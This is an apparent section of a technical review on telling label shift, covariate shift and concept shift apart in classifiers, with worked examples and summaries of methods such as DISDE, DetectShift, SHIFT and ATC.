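Two of the 19 methods train a model for unfavourable mixtures of the classes, to protect it against new class proportions. Neither closed the gap between source and target accuracy, and they often lowered both. On the public insurance task, the accuracy of one method fell from 77.6% to 36.4%, the same as a program that always answered "not covered" would score.

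Label shift may still have been important. Gardner and colleagues tuned every method for accuracy on source data, which rewards a model for favouring the common class and works against the purpose of these two methods. They also gave the methods no information about the target, so they did not test the Bayes correction for known proportions. A crude correction could have helped some models. On the home loan task, reversing the constant answer would have raised accuracy from 43.1% to 56.9%, and this required knowing only that the common class had become the rarer one.

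### Changes in p(y|x)

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), reached a different conclusion from records of income, house moves, public insurance, taxi journeys and road accidents. They divided each loss into a part due to p(x) and a part due to p(y|x) with a method called DISDE, which compares errors on inputs that occur in both populations. Among 169 pairs of source and target with a loss of more than 8 points, 87.2% owed over half of it to p(y|x). (Their introduction gives 80%.)

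The next table shows the seven pairs they studied most closely, with the loss for XGBoost, a tree ensemble. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts and built the last pair by sampling people of different ages. The final column shows how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy across many versions of 22 algorithms.

| Task and shift | Loss (points) | Due to p(y\|x) | Due to p(x) | R² |
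|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 13.0 | 8.6 | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Taxis, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 16.1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.75 |
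| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0 | 11.2 | 0.84 |

Changes in p(x) accounted for a loss of 8.6 points between California and Oregon, more than the entire loss between Mississippi and Hawaii. But where changes in p(y|x) accounted for most of the loss, source accuracy was a poor guide to which model would do best on the target. Gardner and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.81, partly because they pooled different tasks. A task that is easy in the source population tends to be easy in the target too, but this is little help in choosing between models for one task.

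A loss attributed to p(y|x) may still come from label shift, because the division has no separate category for class proportions. Label shift changes only p(y|x) if the inputs carry no information about the class, and only p(x) if the classes do not overlap. In most tasks, it changes both. In the flu clinic, label shift reduced the probability of flu among feverish patients from 80% to 50%, although the illness itself had not changed. Tabular classes often overlap heavily, so some of what Liu and colleagues attribute to p(y|x) could be the same change that Gardner and colleagues measured as label shift.

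### A missing column

Liu and colleagues suspect that changes in p(y|x) are common in tabular data because important facts are missing from the records. They tested this on the income task. Their analysis suggested that the relationship between a person's record and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico for educated people in fields such as management, finance and teaching. These jobs often depend on communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, so Liu and colleagues added a column for English proficiency. With that column, XGBoost's loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1.

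An invented example shows how a missing column can have this effect. Suppose that in both places, among people with a certain job and education, 40% of fluent English speakers and 10% of others earn over $50,000. If 90% of these people are fluent in one place and 20% in the other, the share earning over $50,000 is 37% in the first and 16% in the second. If the data have no language column, people with identical records have different chances of earning that much in the two places, which is concept shift. Adding the column makes the chances for identical records the same in both places, so only the mixture of people differs, which is strict covariate shift.

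Whether a natural shift counts as concept shift or covariate shift can therefore depend on what the records include. The same column did not significantly improve results when the target was South Dakota, so a remedy for one target may not work for another.

Missing information is probably less of a problem for photographs. Liu and colleagues argue that pixels and words usually contain most of the information needed to determine the label, so p(y|x) changes less than in tabular data unless the labels are very noisy. The large share of losses they attribute to changes in p(y|x) should therefore not be taken as an estimate for neural image classifiers.

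### More shifts, from similar data

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) is a later version of this research and covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs and 45 methods. Changes in p(y|x) are again the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model and its settings matters more than the size or kind of shift that a robust method was designed to handle.

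In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 7,650 shifts between places in US census data. They used three prediction tasks (income, house moves and public insurance) and paired each of 51 places as a source with the other 50 as targets, which gave 2,550 shifts per task. They found that changes in p(y|x) caused most of the performance losses.

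The large number of shifts adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same 51 places appear repeatedly. One state with unusual insurance rules would affect 100 of the 2,550 insurance shifts. Zeng and colleagues also used the same kind of census data as the earlier study and divided the losses in the same way, so any label shift would again count partly as a change in p(y|x).

They then tested whether a few labelled examples from the target would help. They wrote each person's record as text, converted the text to an embedding with a language model, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. On the insurance task, further training on 32 labelled target examples raised the network's score by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 shifts with the largest losses from changes in p(y|x).

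This suggests that p(y|x) differed in ways that could not be learned from the source data. But labelled target examples also carry information about the target's class proportions, so the gain could reflect concept shift, label shift or both. The score was macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. Since precision depends on class proportions, macro F1 can change even under pure label shift.

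### Prevalence in medicine

Resampling real medical images creates a pure label shift, though not a natural one, so researchers can measure the effect of changing class proportions alone. Godau and colleagues did this for 30 tasks, including X-rays, brain scans and images from inside the bowel. They developed each classifier with a balanced test set, then drew deployment test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest.

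As the class proportions became more unequal, the networks' probabilities became less well calibrated. Temperature scaling did not solve this. Adding a separate adjustment for each class, fitted to account for the new proportions, kept the calibration error close to zero over the whole range. On the 24 tasks with two classes, recalibration reduced the expected penalty of decisions by 25% on average. If all mistakes carry the same penalty, this means about a quarter fewer errors.

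Decision thresholds also failed to transfer. In these experiments, the cutoff score that worked best for reporting a disease on development data was no longer the best after the prevalence changed. The same applies to a content filter or fraud detector with a threshold tuned on balanced data.

One common performance measure can improve while another worsens, even when the classifier's decisions are identical. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of malignant growths and correctly clears 90% of benign ones, and the share of malignant growths falls from 50% to 10%. The table includes the F1 score for malignant growths and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely predictions match true labels.

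| Measure | 50% malignant | 10% malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, malignant | 80% | 80% |
| Recall, benign | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Accuracy rises because the classifier is better at recognising benign growths, which are now more common. The other two scores fall because false alarms make up more of its positive answers. In the experiments by Godau and colleagues, accuracy differed between the development and deployment data by up to 18 points without recalibration and up to 41 with it. They report the size of the difference but not its direction, so the larger figure need not mean more harm. When one class makes up 91% of the data, a weak classifier that adjusts to this can score far higher than it did on balanced data.

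A natural change in prevalence may not be pure label shift, because recall can change with it, as Murad and colleagues found for diagnostic tests. Applying their average ratios to a test with 90% recall for both sick and healthy people gives 93% for the sick and 81% for the healthy. If half the patients are sick, accuracy is then 87% and precision 83%, whereas both would be 90% under pure label shift. Correcting only for the number of sick patients would not account for this difference.

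The same problem can affect prevalence estimates like those in *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, the journal version of Godau and colleagues' work. A hospital adopting the classifier should therefore check recall on its own labelled cases before relying on the correction.

### Content filters

Overall accuracy can also hide a loss that affects only some inputs. A content filter, for example, could work well on most comments but fail on those about one topic. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces statistical tests for finding subgroups with a large fall in accuracy and checking whether a change in a few variables can explain it. The tests are mainly for tabular data, but they also detected losses in a classifier of toxic comments on online articles, using numerical representations of the text.

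Label shift is also hard to identify when moderators check only the comments that a deployed content filter flags. In an invented example, a site receives 10,000 comments a month. The filter flags 240 toxic comments and 97 harmless ones in the first month, then 480 toxic comments and 94 harmless ones in the second. The number of toxic comments may have doubled from 300 to 600 while recall stayed at 80%, which would be label shift. But similar counts would also result if there were 600 toxic comments in both months and recall rose from 40% to 80% because users stopped disguising their insults.

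To tell them apart, the moderators would need to label a random sample of the comments the filter let through in the first month. If there were 300 toxic comments that month, the filter missed 60, and a sample of 500 would contain about 3 toxic comments. If there were 600, the filter missed 360, and the sample would contain about 19.

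## Telling the shifts apart when test labels are available

With labelled examples from both source and target, an evaluator can compare the distributions that define each shift. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that without target labels, nobody can verify that p(y|x) has stayed the same. With labels, the quickest check needs only two confusion matrices, which count how often a classifier gives each answer to examples of each class.

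### Recall and scores within each class

Label shift leaves the recall of every class unchanged. If every class has the same recall on source and target data, the new class proportions account for the whole change in accuracy. If the recall of any class has changed by more than chance would explain, p(x|y) has changed too.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses this principle to monitor data streams. In experiments on synthetic streams and four real datasets, detectors that tracked the error rate raised excess false alarms under label shift, but a detector that tracked recall and specificity did not.

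With more than two classes, label shift alone can change specificity. Suppose a classifier mistakes 10% of Bs and 30% of Cs for As. If B and C are equally common, its specificity for A is 80%. If C becomes three times as common as B, specificity falls to 75%, even though the classifier's error rates on B and C haven't changed. Prati and de Faria instead use the rows of the confusion matrix. Each row gives the shares of one class's examples that the classifier assigns to each label, and label shift cannot change these shares.

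A change in the scores can also leave recall the same but cause errors once the scores are corrected for new class shares. Suppose some examples of class A used to score 95% for A and now score 65%. With a cutoff of 50%, recall is the same. But if A's share has also fallen from 50% to 20%, the Bayes correction lowers a score of 95% to 83% and a score of 65% to 32%, so these examples now get the wrong label. Comparing each class's score distribution between the source and target data would reveal the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 500 source examples and 200 target examples of a class, a gap of about 11 percentage points is significant at the 5% level.

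### Two confusion matrices

In this invented example, an evaluator has 1,000 labelled examples from each population.

| True class | Source: called A | Called B | Recall | Target: called A | Called B | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 50 | 90% | 176 | 24 | 88% |
| B | 100 | 400 | 80% | 240 | 560 | 70% |

Accuracy falls 11.4 points, from 85% to 73.6%. A's share of the data falls from 50% to 20%, but recall falls as well, so we need to know whether chance could explain the drop in recall.

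The standard error of a recall r measured on n examples is √(r(1 − r)/n). We get the standard error of the difference between two recalls by squaring their standard errors, adding them and taking the square root, which gives 2.7 points for A and 2.4 for B. A's fall of 2 points could easily be due to chance, but B's fall of 10 points is about four standard errors, so this is not pure label shift.

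We can split the loss by changing the proportions first and the recalls second. With the old recalls, the new proportions would lower accuracy to 82%, a loss of 3.0 points. The lower recalls account for the other 8.4, with a standard error of about 2 points. If we change the recalls first, they account for 6.0 points and the proportions for 5.4. The 2.4-point difference is the interaction between the two changes, and it's clearest to report it separately.

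Prati and de Faria use a first-order split, which approximates the effect of each change on its own and can be applied to precision and other measures. With the source data as the baseline, such a split attributes 3.0 points of the accuracy loss to the change in class proportions and 6.0 to the change in recall, and leaves the interaction between them unexplained. Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to split income gaps between groups, as Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*.

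The check needs enough examples of each class. With 100 labelled target examples in the same proportions, the standard error for B's change would be 5.4 points, and the same 10-point fall could be due to chance. If A made up 2% of the target, 1,000 random examples would include about 20 As, and the standard error of A's recall alone would be about 7 points.

The labels must also come from a representative sample, unlike those from moderators who check only flagged comments. If the evaluator in the example received labels only for cases the classifier predicted as B, recall would appear to be 100% for B and 0% for A. Labels that arrive later for one class than for the other do less damage. They distort the class proportions, but recall is still correct if the delay depends only on the class.

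Prati and de Faria use the model's calibrated probabilities in place of missing labels until the real labels arrive, which recovered recall in some of their real settings. But label shift itself makes those probabilities less well calibrated, so labels from a random sample are better evidence of which shift has occurred.

### What scores can refute

Under label shift, the images within each class keep the same distribution, and so does anything computed from them, including a network's scores. A change in the distribution of scores within a class therefore rules out label shift. Matching distributions do not prove label shift, because the images may have changed in a way that the network ignores, but they do justify the Bayes correction for that network, since the correction uses only its scores.

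Strict covariate shift is more fragile, as Tasche (2022) shows in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*. In one example, the input is a single number and 30% of the source data are positive. The source inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, around 1.5 for positives and 0 for negatives. The target inputs are centred at 2.5 and p(y|x) stays fixed, so this is strict covariate shift.

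Suppose an evaluator keeps only the classifier's yes-or-no answer, with the cutoff at p(y|x) = 1/2. The table gives the share of examples that are actually positive among those that received each answer.

| Classifier's answer | True positives, source | True positives, target |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 72% | 85% |
| No | 17% | 30% |

The probability of a positive given the classifier's answer has changed, although the probability given the input has not. A "yes" in the target usually comes from an input further above the cutoff than one in the source, and positives are more common there. An evaluator who assumed covariate shift for the answers would estimate that 63% of the target is positive, but the true figure is 76%. Tasche tries a range of cutoffs and finds that the estimate is wrong at all of them.

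Tasche also proves that a summary of the input preserves strict covariate shift for every target whose inputs can occur in the source if and only if the summary is sufficient. A sufficient summary gives the same class probabilities as the full input. A perfect estimate of the source p(y|x) is sufficient, but a real network's score usually isn't. So if examples that score 80% now turn out to be positive 90% of the time, that doesn't refute strict covariate shift. Refuting it would require evidence about p(y|x) for the full input, which is much harder to obtain for images.

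### DetectShift

Maia Polo and colleagues test all the relevant distributions with a method called DetectShift. They mix labelled source and target examples and train a classifier to predict which dataset each example came from. Its probabilities give an estimate of how much more common an example is in the target:

q(x,y)/p(x,y) = (source examples / target examples) × P(target | x,y) / P(source | x,y)

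If the datasets are equally large and the classifier gives an example an 80% chance of coming from the target, the ratio is 4. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over held-out target examples estimates KL(x,y). A second classifier trained only on the inputs gives KL(x), and class counts give KL(y). By the chain rule, subtracting KL(y) from KL(x,y) leaves KL(x|y), and subtracting KL(x) from KL(x,y) leaves KL(y|x).

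An estimate above zero could still be due to chance, so DetectShift uses permutation tests. To test whether p(x) or p(y) has changed, it shuffles the source and target tags many times and recalculates the divergence. The p-value is

(1 + shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the real one) / (1 + all shuffles)

It tests p(x|y) by shuffling the tags only among examples of the same class, which preserves the class proportions of each dataset. It tests p(y|x) by keeping the inputs and drawing new labels from an estimate of p(y|x). The first three tests control the false alarm rate exactly, but the last controls it only approximately, because a poor estimate of p(y|x) can cause extra false alarms.

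The test names differ between versions of the paper, and no single test diagnoses strict covariate shift in either version. The table shows both sets of names and the pattern to expect from each kind of shift.

| Distribution tested | Name in first version | Name in final version | Under label shift | Under strict covariate shift | Under noise added to every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x) | Covariate shift | Feature shift | Usually changes | Changes | Changes |
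| p(y) | Label shift | Response shift | Changes | Usually changes | Fixed |
| p(x\|y) | Concept shift, type 1 | Conditional shift, type 1 | Fixed | Usually changes | Changes |
| p(y\|x) | Concept shift, type 2 | Conditional shift, type 2 | Usually changes | Fixed | Depends on the data |

In the first version, "covariate shift" means only that p(x) has changed. To diagnose strict covariate shift, an evaluator needs evidence of a change in p(x) and no sign of a change in p(y|x). To diagnose label shift, they need evidence of a change in p(y) and no sign of a change in p(x|y). Both diagnoses rely partly on a test that finds no change, but the test may have missed a change because the sample was too small.

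In simulations with known distributions, Maia Polo and colleagues varied two kinds of shift at a time, with 2,500 training and 2,500 test examples from each population. Each DetectShift test gave a positive result in about 5% of runs when there was no shift, as intended, and in nearly all runs when the shift was large. Shifts in the other distributions did not trigger it. With 500 examples, DetectShift was about as sensitive as existing tests to changes in p(x) and p(y), and more sensitive to changes in the conditional distributions.

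The DetectShift experiments also included label shift in CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Amazon food reviews, created by dividing each class unevenly between source and target. In the strongest version for the ten-class image data, class shares rose from 6% to 14% across the classes in one dataset and fell from 14% to 6% in the other. The KL divergence between the label distributions was only about 0.14 nats. DetectShift found changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) but not in p(x|y), which is the correct pattern for label shift. The comparison methods missed the change in p(y|x).

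The opposite pattern appeared when the source was MNIST and the target mixed in up to 50% of images from USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The tests soon detected changes in p(x) and p(x|y), but not in p(y) or p(y|x). This suggested strict covariate shift, so Maia Polo and colleagues gave more weight to training images that resembled the target, and a logistic regression model predicted better. Strict covariate shift is plausible here because a legible digit has the same label in either collection. But each dataset had only about 310 test images, so the tests could have missed a small change in p(y|x).

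DetectShift measures the size of a shift less reliably when source and target hardly overlap. For example, a classifier can probably separate clean photographs from very noisy ones almost perfectly. The estimated divergence then depends mostly on how close the classifier's probabilities get to 0 and 1, although the permutation test can still detect the shift.

### Shifts that do no harm

A significant p-value shows that a distribution has changed, but not that the classifier has got worse. With 100,000 examples of a class in each dataset, a fall in recall from 90% to 89.5% is more than three standard errors, yet few users would notice it. Feng and colleagues point out that even a large shift in a variable can leave performance unaffected if the model makes little use of that variable. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution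 Shift* that detecting a shift does not reveal its effect on the model.

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that looks for tumours in tissue images. The reference images came from three hospitals that used the same scanner, and the rest came from two hospitals with different scanners. Half the images at each site showed tumours, so there was no label shift.

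| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from reference, two standard measures | about 25 times normal variation | about 25 times normal variation |
| Mahalanobis distance from reference | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in area under the ROC curve | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The model did slightly better at the second hospital, even though by one measure that hospital's images were twice as far from the reference. This is because the scores of healthy and cancerous tissue moved further apart there, whereas at the first hospital both moved towards 50%. The area under the ROC curve depends only on the distribution of scores within each class, so label shift alone could not have changed it.

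### DISDE

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure lost performance instead of distance. Their method, DISDE, is the one that Liu and colleagues applied to census and accident data. It can compare p(y|x) in the two populations only on inputs that occur in both, so it introduces a shared distribution of inputs:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

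A group of inputs that makes up 10% of both populations gets about five times the weight of a group that makes up 19% of one and 1% of the other. Let R_p(x) and R_q(x) be the classifier's error rates at input x in the source and target, and let E_p, E_q and E_s be averages over the source, target and shared inputs. The total change in error then splits into three terms:

(E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p]) + E_s[R_q − R_p] + (E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q])

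1. The first term is large if the inputs that both populations share are harder than the typical source input.
2. The second is large if the classifier makes more mistakes on the same inputs, which requires a change in p(y|x).
3. The third is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

DISDE has no examples drawn from the shared distribution, so it reweights the source and target examples. It trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size, each source example gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target example gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of coming from the source. Inputs that are hard to classify as source or target therefore count most.

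Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that predict whether people are employed. In the first case, they trained a model without education data on people in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. In two other cases, they trained on samples with too many young people and tested on the general population. The table gives each term in percentage points, with its standard error.

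| Training data | Harder shared inputs | Change in p(y\|x) | Inputs rare in source |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 6.3 ± 1.0 | 1.4 ± 0.7 |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 17.2 ± 0.3 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 1.0 | 5.2 ± 0.6 |

DISDE attributes three quarters of the loss in Maryland to a change in p(y|x). This is correct, because people with identical records differed in education. When Cai and colleagues added education to the data and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

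The other two cases needed different remedies. For the model trained only on young people, adding new data from older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Where older people were under-represented in the training data, giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

DISDE can also use a network's internal features in place of the inputs. On satellite images, Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with DANN, a domain alignment method. DANN reduced the performance loss from changes in the features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the loss from changes in how the features relate to the labels rose from almost zero to 5.3 points, so the total hardly improved. Whether a shift looks like covariate shift can therefore depend on the chosen summary of the inputs, which is the fragility Tasche describes.

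### Classes in place of inputs

DISDE can diagnose label shift if it uses the class y in place of the input x. The error rate for a class is 1 minus its recall, so the middle term then measures changes in recall. The outer terms measure changes in class proportions. Under pure label shift, the middle term is zero.

In the example with two confusion matrices, the shared distribution is about 32% A and 68% B. The three terms are 1.8, 7.5 and 2.1 points, which add up to the full loss of 11.4. DISDE attributes the first and third terms, 3.9 points in total, to proportions and the second, 7.5 points, to recall. Both figures lie between those from the two orders of calculation, because the shared proportions lie between the old and new ones.

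Running DISDE both ways can separate label shift from strict covariate shift. Suppose the flu clinic diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever. Its error rate is 20% before and after either of the two shifts. The middle terms still differ:

| Shift at the clinic | Middle term using fever (x) | Middle term using flu (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | +3.7 points | 0 |
| Strict covariate shift | 0 | +1.3 points |

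In each case the outer terms cancel the non-zero middle term, so the total loss is zero.

DISDE compares only two populations at a time, and they must share some inputs. It also requires a measure that averages over examples, such as the error rate, so it doesn't apply directly to the F1 score.

### SHIFT and the subgroups that lose most

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* describes a set of subgroup tests called SHIFT. The user first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss that matter, so that trivial changes don't raise an alarm. SHIFT then tests whether a change in p(x) or in p(y|x) has caused a larger loss in any subgroup. It finds candidate subgroups in one part of the data and tests them on another.

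The second stage looks for variables that could explain the loss. It reverses the logic of the test by starting from the hypothesis that a variable does explain the loss, and SHIFT flags the variable unless the data provide enough evidence against this. A small dataset may therefore leave many variables flagged, and someone who knows the data must choose among them.

In one simulation, two variables shifted but only one affected the labels or the model's predictions. SHIFT flagged only that variable, while three comparison tests flagged both. SHIFT, like DISDE applied to inputs, has no separate test for class proportions.

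On real data, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* examined a neural network that predicts public health insurance. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 points from Nebraska to Louisiana, and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up about half of the target population. According to SHIFT, demographic variables could explain the losses. Using those variables to update the model only for the affected subgroup raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.69 to 0.75. Retraining for everyone raised it to 0.73 but made predictions worse in some other subgroups. The confidence intervals overlap, so the targeted update's advantage in the overall score is uncertain.

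A second case led to a simpler repair. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. It lost 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up about 42% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as the main explanation for changes in both p(x) and p(y|x). The two hospitals' data extracts turned out to count these visits differently. With the count corrected, SHIFT no longer found a significant loss from the change in p(x).

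## Telling the shifts apart without test labels

Evaluators often have labelled source data but only unlabelled target data. As in the flu clinic example, label shift and covariate shift can change p(x) in exactly the same way, so any method that seems to identify the shift from images alone relies on an assumption about which distributions stayed fixed.

### Two explanations for the same images

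The ambiguity extends beyond a single yes-or-no symptom. In another invented example, a lung X-ray looks clear, hazy or opaque, and half the source patients have pneumonia. The last two columns give the chance of pneumonia in the target under each explanation.

| X-ray | Healthy patients, source | Pneumonia patients, source | All, source | All, target | If label shift | If strict covariate shift |
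|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 10% | 40% | 58% | 3% | 12.5% |
| Hazy | 20% | 30% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 60% |
| Opaque | 10% | 60% | 35% | 20% | 60% | 86% |

Both explanations fit the target X-rays perfectly. Under label shift, 20% of the target patients have pneumonia, and under strict covariate shift, 37.6% do. A classifier that reports pneumonia for every hazy or opaque X-ray is 80% accurate on the source. On the target, it is 74% accurate under label shift and 81% accurate under covariate shift, so the evaluator cannot tell whether accuracy has fallen or risen. More unlabelled X-rays would not help, but labels for 50 hazy ones probably would, because the expected number of pneumonia cases among them is about 14 under label shift and 30 under covariate shift.

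Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an evaluator who knows the source distribution and the target's p(x) exactly can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y|x) for the target. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

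Their example uses two normal distributions, and they state that the two explanations give different error rates for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. If the source classes are equally common, a boundary halfway between the two means has the same error rate under both explanations, as diagnosing flu from fever did in the clinic example. Their conclusion still holds because other boundaries give different error rates.

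The same paper proposes a practical way to estimate target accuracy, called average thresholded confidence (ATC). If a classifier is 80% accurate on source data, ATC finds the confidence level that 80% of source examples exceed. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples above that level. On a range of image benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But in the X-ray example, ATC would give the same estimate under both explanations, so it must be wrong under at least one of them.

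The ambiguity remains even when both shifts are allowed at once. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* finds that under factorizable joint shift, which includes label shift and covariate shift as special cases, the target's class shares cannot be determined without further constraints.

### What unlabelled data can rule out

Label shift does have one consequence that unlabelled data can test. If p(x|y) is fixed, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source's class distributions:

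q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x|y)

In the X-ray example, under pure label shift, the share of hazy X-rays must lie between 20% (everyone healthy) and 30% (everyone ill), and that share determines the other two. If the target X-rays were 58% clear, 10% hazy and 32% opaque, no mixture of healthy and ill patients would fit, which would rule out pure label shift.

Strict covariate shift would still be possible, because it allows the appearances found in the source to occur in any proportions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists covariate shift among the assumptions that observable data cannot directly test. Unlabelled data can therefore refute label shift but cannot confirm it, and the target in the table passes the mixture test under either explanation.

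The test is more useful for detailed inputs. In the flu clinic, a mixture of the old classes could produce any share of feverish patients between 20% and 80%. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and a new camera is unlikely to change them in a way that such a mixture could reproduce.

Even under label shift, the unlabeled target data may not determine the new class shares. According to *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), they do so only if the class distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. If images of class C had the same distribution as an equal mixture of images from A and B, a target set containing only C would look the same as one that was half A and half B.

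For real images, Lipton and colleagues suggest a version of the mixture test that uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar examples are within each dataset with how similar they are across the two. An evaluator estimates the target's class shares, weights the source images to match them, and measures the MMD between the weighted source and the target. Under label shift, any remaining discrepancy should come only from sampling error and errors in the estimated shares. In practice, the evaluator compares features computed from the images, so the test can miss changes that the features do not capture.

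### Estimating the new prior from a confusion matrix

Lipton and colleagues estimate the new class shares from a classifier's answers. With two classes, their method is the same as ACC, which González and colleagues tested. Because label shift leaves the rows of the confusion matrix unchanged, the share of target examples that receive answer i is

share of answer i = Σ (rate of answer i in class j) × q(j)

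Source data supply the rates and unlabelled target data supply the shares of answers, which leaves a set of linear equations for q.

Their motivating example is a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Suppose that on source data it flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of healthy ones. Then

0.05 = 0.60 q + 0.0004 (1 − q)

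so q = 0.0496 / 0.5996, or 8.3%. The estimate is higher than 5% because the classifier misses 40% of cases.

The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but its confusion matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this means it must flag one class at a different rate from the other. Every class in the target must also occur in the source.

The estimate can be imprecise when a class is rare in the source data. Among 10,000 August patients, only about 10 would have pneumonia, so the standard error of the 60% recall would be about 15 percentage points. Raising or lowering the recall by one standard error changes the January estimate to 6.6% or 11.2%. Lipton and colleagues recommend labelling equal numbers of each class when possible. They also prove that the error bound grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to non-invertible, which happens when the classifier confuses some classes.

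### When p(x|y) has changed too

Suppose pneumonia is no more common in January than in August, but a new scanner makes the classifier flag 4.9% of healthy patients. The classifier again flags about 5% of all patients, so the estimate is still 8.3%. That is over 80 times the true share, and the error can't be detected from the yes-or-no answers.

The classifier's answers can still provide evidence against label shift if they imply a pneumonia share far above 100% or below zero. For example, if the classifier flagged 70% of January patients, the equation would give a share of 117%. No mixture of the two classes could produce that many positive answers, because the classifier flags only 60% of patients even when all of them are ill.

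In *The dashboard says “perfect”*, Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) show such a failure on real data. They trained classifiers to detect attacks in network traffic from 2017 and applied them to traffic from 2018. To estimate the new class shares, they used the method of Saerens and colleagues, which also assumes that p(x|y) is fixed. The method estimated that 75% of the 2018 traffic was harmless, when the true share was 28.5%, and put three kinds of attack at about 1% or less, although each made up 14.2%. The attackers' tools had changed, so the new attacks looked like harmless traffic to the classifier.

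Correcting for the estimated shares lowered the classifier's macro F1 score from 0.32 to 0.30, which is within the variation between runs. When Ahmed and colleagues trained on 2018 data and tested on 2017 data, the correction lowered the score much more, from 0.37 to 0.22. They describe the estimated shares as a way to test the label-shift assumption without test labels, but they needed the true labels to see that the estimate was wrong.

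ATC also failed on this data. One model very confidently classified almost all traffic as harmless, and ATC predicted that the model would be 100% accurate, but its accuracy on the 2018 data was 28.5%. Of the signals in the study that needed no labels, only one worked in all 12 trials. It measured how often a method that lists every plausible class for an example did not list exactly one. This signal can warn of a change but does not identify the kind of shift.

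### *Failing Loudly*

An evaluator can also test whether a classifier's outputs have changed, without estimating class shares. Lipton and colleagues proposed this as a test for label shift because, under their assumptions, the distribution of predicted classes changes if and only if the class shares do. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) extended the test to a classifier's full list of probabilities and tried it on many kinds of shift.

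They altered test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in several ways:

- adding Gaussian noise
- rotating, moving and enlarging images
- making adversarial changes, which are small changes designed to fool a classifier
- removing some or all images of one class
- combining changes to the images with changes to the class shares

Most changes came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a shift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests examine one number at a time, such as the probability of one class, and use a stricter significance threshold to correct for running many tests. An autoencoder is a network that compresses images, and a domain classifier predicts whether an image comes from the source or target data.

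| What the test compares | Test | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's chosen classes | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Untrained autoencoder's features | MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's probabilities worked best overall, even though many of the shifts violated the assumption behind the original test. They were much more sensitive to shift than the predicted classes alone, because the probabilities can change without changing the predicted class.

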